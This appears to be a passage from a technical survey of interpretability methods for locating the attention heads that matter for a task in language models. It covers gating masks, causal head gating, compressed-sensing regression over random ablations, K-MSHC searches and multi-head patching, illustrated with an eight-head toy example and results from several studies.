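The first term is low when the gated model does the task well. The second term penalizes open gates. It uses the sum of the gate values because a count of open gates has no useful gradient. A head is worth keeping only if closing its gate would raise the task loss by more than $\lambda$, given the state of the other gates.

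The last step is to choose a set of heads, usually by keeping every head whose gate is above 0.5. Researchers should then retest the model with every gate set to exactly 0 or 1, because heads that do the task with fractional gates may not do it once the gates are rounded.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used a version of this objective to find heads that GPT-2 XL could do without when predicting Wikipedia text. Each training step went as follows:

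1. Run the original model on a batch of eight text sequences and record its loss.
2. Set each of the 1,200 gates to 1 if $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, then run the gated model on the same batch.
3. Calculate $\max(0, \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}) + \lambda\sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$, with $\lambda = 0.0001$.
4. Calculate the gradient as if each gate had been $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ instead of 0 or 1. This approximation, the straight-through estimator, is necessary because the jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient.
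5. Update every $\alpha_h$ with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01.

Every $\alpha_h$ started at 5, so each gate started at about 0.99. AdamW changes each value by roughly the learning rate per step, so a gate takes about 500 of the 1,000 steps to close. When the gated model predicts the batch better than the original, the first term of the loss is zero and only the penalty remains.

The final mask closed 729 heads and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.08 to 9.16 on separate text. Closing the same number of random heads raised it to an average of 146.82 over five draws. Fitting the mask took about 16,000 forward passes and 8,000 backward passes of one sequence each, whereas noising every head individually on 1,000 prompts would take about 1.2 million forward passes.

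### What joint fitting can find

The eight-head example shows why adjusting the gates together can reveal heads that testing one at a time misses. Suppose the gates of C and D, $c$ and $d$, can take any value from 0 to 1, and the two heads' shared part of the output is $2(c + d - cd)$. The output then changes with $c$ at a rate of $2(1-d)$. When D's gate is fully open, this rate is zero, which is why noising C has no effect. But the penalty starts to close both gates, and as $d$ falls, the output begins to depend on $c$.

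One of the two gates ends up open and the other closed. If C's gate happens to be slightly lower, D becomes more valuable and its gate opens, which makes C less valuable still. A tiny difference in the starting values or the order of the prompts can determine which gate stays open. In the same way, two of E, F and G stay open and the third closes, although all three had looked irrelevant in both kinds of single-head test.

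If the task loss is minus the output, the best set at each penalty is:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Heads kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B, one of C and D, two of E, F and G, and H | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | A, B, one of C and D, and two of E, F and G | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | One of C and D | 2.0 |

At the two lower penalties, six answers are equally good, and a single fit returns one of them. The result also depends on the starting point. If A and B both start closed, opening either one alone adds nothing, so the penalty keeps both closed.

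Greedy search is an alternative that needs no gradients. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) builds a set of heads by repeatedly adding whichever head causes the largest further drop when ablated along with those already in the set. This can identify a backup head once the heads it stands in for have been ablated. But the search considers only the 30 heads with the largest individual ablation effects, whereas a mask starts with every head in the model, so the search might never consider heads like E, F and G.

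### Heads that filter a list

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) learned a mask because patching single heads had not been enough. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. They had noticed that some middle-layer heads attended from the last token to the matching item, and they suspected that these heads' query vectors encoded the condition "is a fruit".

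To test this, they used a source prompt whose task was to pick a fruit from a list, and a destination prompt whose task was to pick a vehicle from a different list that also contained a fruit. They copied a head's query from the last token of the source prompt into the destination run. If the query carries the condition, the model should output the fruit in the destination list. The correct answers to the two prompts and the target answer all differed, so copying the source answer would not count as success.

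Patching one head often failed to change the model's choice. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the other filter heads, which still carry the original condition, and to backup mechanisms that counteract the patch. They therefore learned a mask $m_h$ over all the heads, which mixes the two queries:

$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\, q_h^{\text{source}} + (1 - m_h)\, q_h^{\text{destination}}$$

An open gate here transplants a head's query, and a closed one leaves the head alone. The objective raises the score of the target item $c^*$ relative to the average of the other items $c$ in the destination list $C$:

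$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathrm{logit}(c^*) + \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \neq c^*}\mathrm{logit}(c) + \lambda \sum_h |m_h|$$

With 1,024 training examples and $\lambda = 0.02$, the mask selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. The strongest, L35H19, raised the target's logit by 3.55 on its own. Only eight heads individually raised it by more than 0.25, and many had an effect close to zero or slightly negative. A ranking by individual effect would probably have left those heads out. Some of them may still help by lowering the scores of the other items, which the objective rewards but the individual effects do not capture.

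Sen Sharma and colleagues evaluated the full set of 79 heads with a "causality" score, the share of prompt pairs for which patching the queries of all these heads makes the target the highest-scoring item in the list. On 512 new pairs, the score was 0.863, and patching raised the target's logit by an average of 9.03. They patched the queries at the last two tokens, averaging each query over several versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions. Without the averaging, the patch sometimes transferred the position of the source answer as well as the condition.

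The heads still scored 0.80 when no item in the source list fitted the question, so they can't just be carrying the source answer. The same 79 heads scored 0.836 when the condition was a person's profession and 0.504 when it was nationality, but only 0.041 when it was whether words rhyme. This suggests that they filter by meaning, not by just any property.

The researchers learned separate masks for five variations of the task. They then blocked each set of heads by limiting the last token's attention to the start of the prompt. The intact model had answered every test question correctly.

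| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter in a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

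The selected heads are clearly necessary for the first four tasks, but the model has other ways to do the last two. The multiple-choice result is far below what guessing among a few letters would give, so blocking those heads may also have disrupted the format of the answer. When the question comes before the list, the model can mark whether each item matches while reading it, and patching the filter heads has almost no effect.

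Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared their 79 filter heads with other sets of the same size. Function-vector heads had a causality score of 0.002, while random heads and induction heads that copy tokens scored zero. Induction heads that copy concepts scored only 0.080, even though they raised the target's logit by 5.23. This shows that filter heads are a different group, but none of the other sets was chosen for this task.

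A fairer test uses each method to select 79 heads for filtering. The learned mask scored highest here too. However, its training objective is close to the causality score, and 79 heads was the mask's best-scoring size across the penalties tested. Other methods may do better with a different number.

### Causal head gating

The method that Nam and colleagues call causal head gating applies to any dataset of prompts and target texts, with no need for matched clean and corrupted prompts. It multiplies each head's output by a gate $G_h$, so a closed gate is a zero ablation, and minimises:

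$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term measures how badly the gated model predicts the target text $y$ after the prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$ is the sigmoid's input for gate $G_h$, clipped so that this term never outweighs the first. Unlike in the earlier penalty, a positive $\lambda$ opens gates and a negative one closes them.

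After one fit without a penalty, the researchers continue from the resulting gates in two separate fits. One uses a positive $\lambda$ to produce the gates $G^+$, and the other uses a negative $\lambda$ to produce $G^-$. The shared starting point makes it less likely that the two fits settle on unrelated sets. Comparing them sorts the heads into three roles:

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
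| Facilitating | Open | Open | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Closed | Closed | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | Open | Closed | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

In a single fit, the gate of an irrelevant head would stay at its initial value, so an open gate would not show that the head matters. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same three roles to find heads that contribute to overconfident errors.

The label "irrelevant" also covers redundant heads. In the eight-head example, C and D can both stay open in $G^+$, but $G^-$ needs only one of them, so the other gets the same label as a head that does nothing.

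Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, syntax and commonsense questions, with ten random seeds for each combination. Starting from the $G^+$ gates, they switched heads off in order of each score. As expected from the labels, removing facilitating heads made the target text less likely, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made it more likely.

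The labels themselves varied greatly between seeds. The table gives the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, with ranges across the four models:

| Task | On average | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

About 70% of heads appeared in at least one of the ten syntax fits. The figure would have been about 95% if each fit had picked 25.6% of the heads at random, and 25.6% if every fit had picked the same heads. The fits therefore favour some heads but can use many others in their place. The interfering label is even less stable, since at most 1.3% of heads had it in all ten fits, while 13.8% to 59.2% had it at least once.

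Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A head may therefore look irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in the next, which is a good reason to fit many masks for each task. But random variation in the fitting would also produce a gap between the last two columns, since a head with a 90% chance of counting as facilitating in each fit would count as facilitating in all ten only 35% of the time.

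### How gating compares with mediation analysis

Nam and colleagues describe gating as more sensitive than mediation analysis but less precise. On this view, mediation analysis misses many heads that matter but rarely selects one that doesn't, while gating finds most of the heads that matter but also selects many that don't. If so, most heads that mediation analysis selects should also have high facilitation scores.

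They tested this prediction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For six of the function-vector tasks, they selected heads whose average indirect effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. For a second set of tasks, which involved completing abstract patterns such as ABA, they selected heads with statistically significant patching effects. They then fitted 10 masks for each function-vector task and 20 for each pattern task, and gave each head its highest facilitation score across all fits.

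The heads from mediation analysis had significantly higher facilitation scores in both sets of tasks ($p < 10^{-8}$ and $p < 10^{-15}$), so gating tends to recover them. This does not show that the additional heads from gating really contribute, because there was no independent list of correct heads to compare them with. Taking the maximum over many fits also increases the chance that an irrelevant head gets a high score. Gating is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist heads, but being shortlisted is weaker evidence that a head contributes than a large patching effect is.

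A facilitation score also doesn't show what a head contributes. To do well on the mathematics dataset, a model must understand English, reason about numbers and format equations, and a head that helps with any of these can count as facilitating.

To separate such jobs, Nam and colleagues fitted masks that preserve one version of a task and disrupt another. One version gave the model examples, while the other gave it an instruction and a single example. They fitted each mask on five tasks and tested it on the sixth. On singular-to-plural conversion, the mask meant to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 92% and accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero. The reverse mask worked less well. It lowered accuracy with examples to zero, but it also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

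The preserved version held up well on three of the six tasks when it used instructions and on four when it used examples. This suggests that the two abilities rely on partly separate heads. However, the objective rewards any damage to the unwanted version, so a mask could succeed by disrupting how the model reads the prompt's layout without affecting how it works out the task.

### The penalty sets the size of the set

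A reported count such as "79 heads" depends partly on the choice of the penalty $\lambda$. In the filter study, a smaller penalty kept heads that added noise, while a larger one removed heads that mattered, and both lowered the causality score. Sen Sharma and colleagues chose the value that worked best for Llama-3.3-70B and used it for their other models too.

The right penalty depends on the scale of the task loss. If two tasks get the same $\lambda$ but one has a loss that varies ten times as much, its mask tends to keep more heads, even if the signal is equally concentrated in both. We therefore can't conclude from the number of open gates that one task uses more heads than another. It is more informative to refit the mask with several penalties and plot performance against the number of heads, with random sets of heads of the same sizes for comparison.

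A penalty that closes gates also leaves out redundant heads. To find them, researchers can ablate the first set of heads with the usual replacement values and learn a second mask over the remaining heads. In the eight-head example, they could still find D with a second mask after ablating C and two of E, F and G.

### Masks that change how the remaining heads work

Closing hundreds of gates puts a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Gradient descent can converge to any state that lowers the loss, including one in which the remaining heads do the task in a new way.

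The pruned GPT-2 XL shows signs of this. It predicted the Wikipedia text better than the intact model, so the mask had done more than remove unused parts. It also lost most of its ability to reproduce memorised passages, completing only 315 of 5,590 correctly, although the training objective did not include memorisation. The remaining heads spread their attention more widely, which raised the average entropy of a head's attention on memorised text from about 1.27 to 3.53.

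Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that removing heads changed the input to later layers. Part of the increase could instead come from removing heads that already had low entropy, but not all of it. The total entropy rose from 1,528 across all 1,200 heads to 1,664 across the 471 that remained. Since entropy is never negative, removing heads can't by itself raise the total, so the entropy of at least some remaining heads must have risen.

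Masks can also include components that lower the causality score. When Sen Sharma and colleagues learned a finer mask over components within each head, it scored 0.627. Excluding components from layer 52 onwards raised the score to 0.811. When the condition was a person's profession, the same exclusion raised it from 0.420 to 0.773.

Large differences between the selected heads' attention patterns in the gated and intact models suggest that the mask has created a new solution, as does a gated model that outperforms the intact one. Testing the selected heads on other prompt templates can show whether that solution depends on the training prompts. Regression on random ablations reduces this risk because it measures each head in many states of the model, rather than in one state that an optimiser has selected.

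### What agreement between seeds can show

Masks that perform almost identically can select different heads. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which heads to rescale to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Across three seeds, the selected sets shared about 74% of their heads on average (a Jaccard overlap of 0.583, compared with 0.111 for random selections). The model blocked an average of 96.74% of attacks, almost the same as the 96.58% in the original run.

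Redundancy could explain such differences, and so could near-ties at the cut-off. *MechSparse* (2026), which keeps the components with the highest causal scores, reports an overlap of only 0.560 between its head selections, although the scores had a correlation of 0.999 across seeds. It attributes the low overlap to near-ties.

Swapping heads between the two sets can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose head X appears only in the first set and head Y only in the second. If removing X from the first set harms performance and adding Y restores it, the heads can substitute for each other. If removing X makes no difference, X was probably a borderline choice.

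When several seeds select the same heads, the result is repeatable for that model, dataset, objective and penalty. The selection is then less likely to be due to chance, but other sets may work equally well. Seeds often change only the order of the training data, so every fit may start from the same gate values and tend towards the same solution. Varying the starting values as well, or excluding the first set and fitting again, is a better test for alternatives. Fits with different seeds can also select the same set when it works only in the gated model, because they all use the same flawed objective.

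Agreement between masks also doesn't predict what would happen if the model were retrained. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared separately trained versions of the same transformers and found that heads in the middle layers varied the most. Most of Llama-3.3-70B's filter heads are in its middle layers, so even a mask that is the same for every seed may describe only that one trained model.

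## Ablating many heads at once to recover the few that matter

Researchers can ablate many random subsets of heads instead of tuning gates, measure the model's performance each time, and use regression to estimate each head's contribution. A single run reveals little about any particular head, but across all the runs, each head is ablated alongside many different combinations of others, so the regression can separate its effect from theirs.

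### Compressed sensing for heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, took this idea from compressed sensing, a family of techniques for reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has components. Suppose a model has $N$ heads and the researchers test $M$ random subsets. The entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if subset $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $y_i$ is the model's accuracy without that subset. The estimated effects are then:

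$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads ablated, and $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from ablating head $j$. The first term fits the coefficients to the measured accuracies. The second is the Lasso penalty, which sets small coefficients to exactly zero. The most negative coefficients belong to the heads whose ablation lowers accuracy the most.

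The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a small number $k$ of the $N$ heads matter much for the task. In theory, the number of measurements needed should then grow in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$. For five heads out of 1,024, this expression is about 27, and the number of measurements is some constant multiple of it. Additivity means that ablating several heads does about as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The regression treats any interaction between heads as noise.

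For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, the search went as follows:

1. Take 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.
2. Draw 100 random subsets, each with about 2% of the 1,024 heads, so that every head appears in roughly the same number of subsets.
3. Zero the heads in one subset, measure accuracy on the 100 problems, and repeat for every subset.
4. Fit the regression and keep the five heads with the most negative coefficients.
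5. Zero those five together and test the model on the full dataset and on unrelated tasks.

Each run removed about 20 heads, and each head was removed in only about two runs. Greedy search, which retests the heads after each removal, takes 5,120 evaluations to find five heads, about 50 times as many as this method.

The table shows how many percentage points each task lost when Bair and colleagues ablated the five chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the random-subset method's average over repeated runs.

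| Task | Greedy (5,120 evaluations) | Ranking of single heads (1,024) | Random subsets (100–200) | Random subsets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Listing swear words | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 |

The paper compares greedy search with a run that did better than the average run on all four tasks. On average, random subsets did less damage than the simple ranking on three of the tasks, but they used far fewer evaluations.

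### How specific the five heads are

Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so the selected heads clearly matter more than a typical set. To check for general damage, Bair and colleagues averaged accuracy over four unrelated benchmarks. Across six Llama and Qwen models, ablating the maths heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 22.8 to 60.5 points but lowered this average by at most 1.3 points.

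The unrelated benchmarks are multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires a written solution, so damage to long answers could be mistaken for damage to maths. But ablating the heads chosen on GSM8K also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, which counts against this explanation because Arithmetic uses the same kind of scoring as the unrelated benchmarks. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, however, ablating the GSM8K heads lowered GSM8K accuracy from 32.9% to 10.1% but Arithmetic accuracy only from 51.7% to 49.7%.

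An average can also hide a larger drop on one benchmark. Ablating the coding heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the average across four general benchmarks by 3.7 points, but accuracy on one of them, HellaSwag, fell by 9.1 points.

The small losses on other tasks are partly a result of filtering. The search sometimes returned "universal heads", whose ablation damages many tasks at once, and the researchers removed these from the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, zeroing L1H29 alone cut GSM8K accuracy by 77.3 points and made the model repeat itself. Removing such heads is sensible when the goal is to find task-specific ones, but it makes the remaining heads look more specific as a group.

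The method is much better at finding strong heads than weak ones. With 100 subsets, it recovered on average half of the top two heads from the single-head ranking, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 subsets, these figures rose to 67%, 53% and 27%. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the effect in maths, and that the rest hardly matter. Ablating that pair lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points, and an earlier study of arithmetic found that they attend to the two numbers in a sum.

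The remaining heads may matter more than this suggests. In the run shown in the table, ablating the highest-ranked head alone lowered accuracy by 28.1 points, the top two by 30.7, the top three by 33.8, the top four by 39.6 and all five by 48.4. The fifth head therefore added more to the drop than the second, third or fourth did.

### How the ablation rate changes what the regression can see

The eight-head example shows why random subsets can reveal a head that single tests score at zero. E, F and G share a part of the output worth 2, which needs at least two of them. Suppose a random subset includes each head independently with probability $p$. Ablating E then makes a difference only when exactly one of F and G is also missing, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. The average effect of ablating E is therefore:

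$$2 \times 2p(1-p) = 4p(1-p)$$

The same reasoning gives $2(1-p)$ for A or B, each of which matters only while the other works, and $2p$ for C or D, each of which matters only once the other has gone. With enough subsets and no penalty, the regression coefficients equal minus these averages:

| Heads | Average effect | $p = 0.02$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | $2(1-p)$ | 1.96 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
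| C, D | $2p$ | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| E, F, G | $4p(1-p)$ | 0.08 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| H | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The averages approach the single-head noising scores as $p$ approaches 0 and the denoising scores as $p$ approaches 1. E scores zero at both extremes, but at $p = 0.5$ it looks as important as A and more than three times as important as H.

The averages also don't show how few subsets provide any evidence at low rates. The output from E, F and G disappears only if a subset includes at least two of them. That happens in half of all subsets at $p = 0.5$, but in only 0.7% at $p = 0.05$ and 0.12% at $p = 0.02$. With 100 subsets at $p = 0.02$, the setting for maths in Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that any subset includes at least two of the three is about 11%, so E would look completely irrelevant in the other 89% of searches.

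The Lasso penalty makes weak heads even harder to find. In a large sample with independent ablations, it shrinks every coefficient towards zero by about $\lambda / (p(1-p))$ and sets any smaller ones to zero. Bair and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$, which gives a threshold of 0.51 at $p = 0.02$. That is half a percentage point if $y$ records accuracy from 0 to 100, but 51 percentage points if $y$ runs from 0 to 1. Anyone reusing the published setting should first check the scale of $y$.

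### Why heavy ablation fails in a real model

Although $p = 0.5$ works best in the example, it is too high for Llama-3.1-8B. It would remove 512 heads, and losing the universal heads alone would ruin most runs. Zeroing either L1H29 or L1H31 takes GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to about 1%. The share of ablated subsets that include at least one of them rises from 4% at $p = 0.02$ to 75% at $p = 0.5$. Once accuracy is near zero, removing another head can't lower it much further, so we can learn almost nothing about the other heads from those runs.

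This is why Bair and colleagues recommend starting with rates between 0.01 and 0.05, and tried nothing above 0.1. Keeping the known universal heads on in every subset would probably allow a higher rate, as would measuring log-probability, which has no such floor. But finding redundant heads would still require removing several at once, and a model missing a large share of its heads may no longer do the task in its usual way.

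### What an additive model cannot say

At $p = 0.5$, all seven heads from A to G have coefficients of the same size. The regression shows that they matter, but not that A works with B, that C and D replace each other, or that E, F and G form a group of three. Fitting it at two rates would help a little. Between $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.5$, A's effect falls, H's stays the same, and those of C and E both rise, so C and E would still look like the same kind of head.

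Adding a term for every pair of heads gives more information, but it can also mislead. In the example, the interaction is −2 for A and B and +2 for C and D, at any rate. For E and F, it depends on G. If G works, E and F can each cover for the other, and the interaction is +2. If G is missing, the model needs both, and the interaction is −2. The average is:

$$2(1-p) - 2p = 2 - 4p$$

At $p = 0.5$ the interaction is exactly zero, so E, F and G would still look like three unrelated contributors in a model with every pair term. At $p = 0.05$ it is 1.8, but subsets with both heads missing are then rare.

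A related method, ProxySPEX, does estimate interactions. Its original experiments used 5,000 evaluations for each block of three layers. Bair and colleagues ran it with 500 evaluations on one three-layer block that contains the two strongest maths heads. Ablating the five heads it chose lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points. Ablating five heads chosen by the additive method, which searched the whole model with 300 evaluations, lowered it by 41.1. They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. That seems right when two heads dominate, but the comparison provides little evidence about a signal that several weak heads share.

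It is more practical to use the regression only to shortlist heads, then ablate combinations of those heads directly. Five heads form 31 sets and eight form 255, so testing every set takes about as much compute as the search itself.

Some tasks may not depend on a small set of heads. When Bair and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, ablating the top five lowered accuracy by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points, and greedy search did not produce a large drop either. These small drops could mean that many heads each contribute a little, that backup heads take over, or that the knowledge lies mostly in the MLP layers.

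### Minimally sufficient head circuits

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, build redundancy into the definition of the set. They look for the smallest set of heads $H$ such that removing all of $H$ and then putting back any $K$ of its heads restores enough of the task. If $S$ is the task score, $M$ the whole model and $B$ a baseline with the important heads removed, then every choice of $K$ heads $H' \subseteq H$ must satisfy:

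$$S\big((M \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \ge S(B) + \epsilon\,\big(S(M) - S(B)\big)$$

In the eight-head example, C and D fit this description with $K = 1$ for their part of the output, and E, F and G with $K = 2$. An additive score leaves out the information that $K$ provides.

Any set of exactly $K$ heads passes the formula, because putting all of them back restores the whole model. The formula therefore needs one more condition, that the model does poorly without $H$. Chowdhary and colleagues also list this as a property of the circuit, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

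Their algorithm, Search-K-MSHC, approximates the answer in two stages:

1. Ablate every head in five neighbouring layers, slide this window through the model, and give each layer the smallest drop from any window that contains it.
2. Take all the heads in the top quarter of layers as candidates, and remove them to form the baseline.
3. Draw ten random subsets of $k$ candidates, starting with half of them, and put each subset back into the baseline.
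4. If the worst subset falls below the threshold, discard all its heads. If it passes, halve $k$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $k$ has come down to $K$, which was 10 in the experiments.

(The printed pseudocode starts each layer's smallest drop at zero, so a positive drop could never replace it. The starting value should presumably be very large.)

If heads A and B work only together, a subset that contains A but not B scores badly, so the search may discard the whole subset, including A, even though the task needs A. Like any search that screens whole layers first, it can also miss heads that oppose one another.

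The researchers applied the search to Gemma-9B and three kinds of yes-or-no task: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an equation is correct, and whether a short word problem has the right answer. They compressed the final layer's representation to at most five dimensions and measured how well a linear classifier could separate correct examples from incorrect ones, rather than scoring the model's own answers. The heads they found therefore help keep the information readable, but the model does not necessarily use it.

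The threshold for counting the task as restored was also low. On equations, ablating the most important layers lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.55, when guessing would give 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, putting back ten heads had to raise the score only to 0.66.

Across 20 trials, grammar relied mostly on heads in layers 0 to 6, word problems on heads in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20, and equations on heads throughout the model. Chowdhary and colleagues then compared the heads that the search selected most often for each task. They call heads "weak" if they pass only a loose cut-off and "strong" if they also pass a strict one. Under the loosest cut-off, grammar and equations shared about 20% of their heads. Under a stricter one, equations shared about 10% with word problems and about 9% with grammar. Under the strictest, the tasks had few heads in common.

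"Weak" here refers to how often the search selects a head, not how much the head changes the output. A head could appear in half of the trials because it has a small effect, because other heads can replace it, or because using ten random subsets per round makes the search noisy. The researchers suspect that each task has several equivalent circuits.

The difference between 10% and 9% is too small to support a strong conclusion. The overlaps also need to be compared with chance. If the loosest cut-off keeps half of all heads, two random selections would overlap by 33%, which is more than the 20% that grammar and equations shared.

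### Patching a set drawn from a chain of reasoning

A signal can be spread over time as well as over heads. Language models often do better on maths problems when prompted to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) searched for the heads behind this improvement in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 32 short word problems.

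The clean run included the reasoning, and the corrupted run went straight to the answer. For every token of the reasoning, the researchers took one head's output and patched it into the corrupted run just after the words "The answer is". They measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved towards those of the clean run. Patching one head at a time made no meaningful difference.

They therefore patched several heads together. They grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, averaged each head's effect within each group, and kept the top three heads for each group. If a head appeared in several groups, they used only its activation from the group where it had worked best. Patching the whole set reduced the average divergence from the clean run from 0.387 to 0.242, on a scale from 0 to 0.693. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did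 not reproduce the effect.

Dura and colleagues interpret this as coordination among the heads, but many small effects that simply add up would give the same result. The search also used single-head scores to choose the set, so it could still miss heads like E, F and G.

The researchers chose heads separately for each of the 32 problems, often around a dozen at a time. In total, the selections covered only 89 to 99 different heads, compared with 175 to 186 when the researchers ranked heads by their response to random activations. L14H10 came up repeatedly. The choice of heads for a given problem also depended on the metric. Sets chosen by overall divergence and sets chosen by the margin of the correct answer overlapped by 56.4% on average, while the random-activation versions of these two sets overlapped by 7.5%.

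Zeroing the selected heads gave the following accuracies:

| Heads zeroed | With reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Selected by divergence | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Selected with random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Random heads | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

The selected heads matter far more than random ones when the model reasons in words. The third row is a harder test because its heads respond strongly to any disturbance. The scores there are zero versus four correct answers out of 32 (paired sign test, p = 0.125), so general sensitivity to disturbance could explain much of the damage. The selected heads also affect bare equations such as "14 + 312 =", which suggests that they aren't specific to written reasoning.

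### Heads whose removal improves a task

The same searches can find heads that reduce a model's performance. In the random-subset regression, these heads have the most positive coefficients, so finding candidates takes no extra runs.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads directly in three models with about 3 billion parameters. They zeroed every head alone on a discovery set and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tested all 165 pairs and triples from those ten, picked the best set of one to three heads, and measured its effect on new examples. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

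| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +13.1 | +1.4 | +6.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Choosing a sentence ending (HellaSwag) | +1.3 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | +1.6 | +1.8 | +5.2 |

Performance improved in every case on data not used in the selection, which is good evidence that such sets exist. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some of the other gains are less certain on their own. For example, SmolLM3's net gain on MBPP is eight more correct programs out of 500, which would not be statistically significant if the ablation changed the outcome of 17 or more problems.

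Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their first stage can miss heads that help only when removed together. If two heads each produce the same harmful signal, removing one leaves the signal in place, so neither head ranks in the top ten.

They also prove that ordinary training can create heads of this kind. Their toy model has three attention heads and learns two tasks that share an input feature. Task A should give the feature a weight of 0, and task B should give it a weight of $a$. The model gets no signal of which task it is doing, so the best compromise is $a/2$, which leaves each task with a squared error of $a^2/4$. Starting from small random weights, gradient descent concentrates each feature almost entirely in one head. There is a 4 in 9 chance that the head with the shared feature contains neither of the two features used by only one task. In that case, removing the head reduces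 the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to $a^2$.

The full toy model is the best possible compromise between the tasks, so the head is not a training error. This fits the earlier finding that heads that hinder Pythia-410M on a number-labelling task help it produce opposites. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism explains their results in language models.

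### Cost and assumptions compared

An evaluation in this table is one pass through a whole set of test examples with some heads changed:

| Search | Cost | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy ablation, five heads of 1,024 | 5,120 evaluations | Each new head shows an effect once the earlier ones are gone | An ordered set |
| Random subsets with Lasso | 100–400 evaluations per setting | Few heads matter, and their effects roughly add | One coefficient per head |
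| Search-K-MSHC | One evaluation per five-layer window and ten per pruning round, for each trial | Important heads share layers and can replace one another | A set of which any $K$ heads should be enough |
| Sequential multi-head patching | One forward pass per head and reasoning token, for each problem | Single-head scores rank the right heads highest, even if each score is small | A set for each problem |
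| Screening, then pairs and triples | 741 to 837 evaluations | Every useful head is in the top ten alone | Up to three heads whose removal helps |

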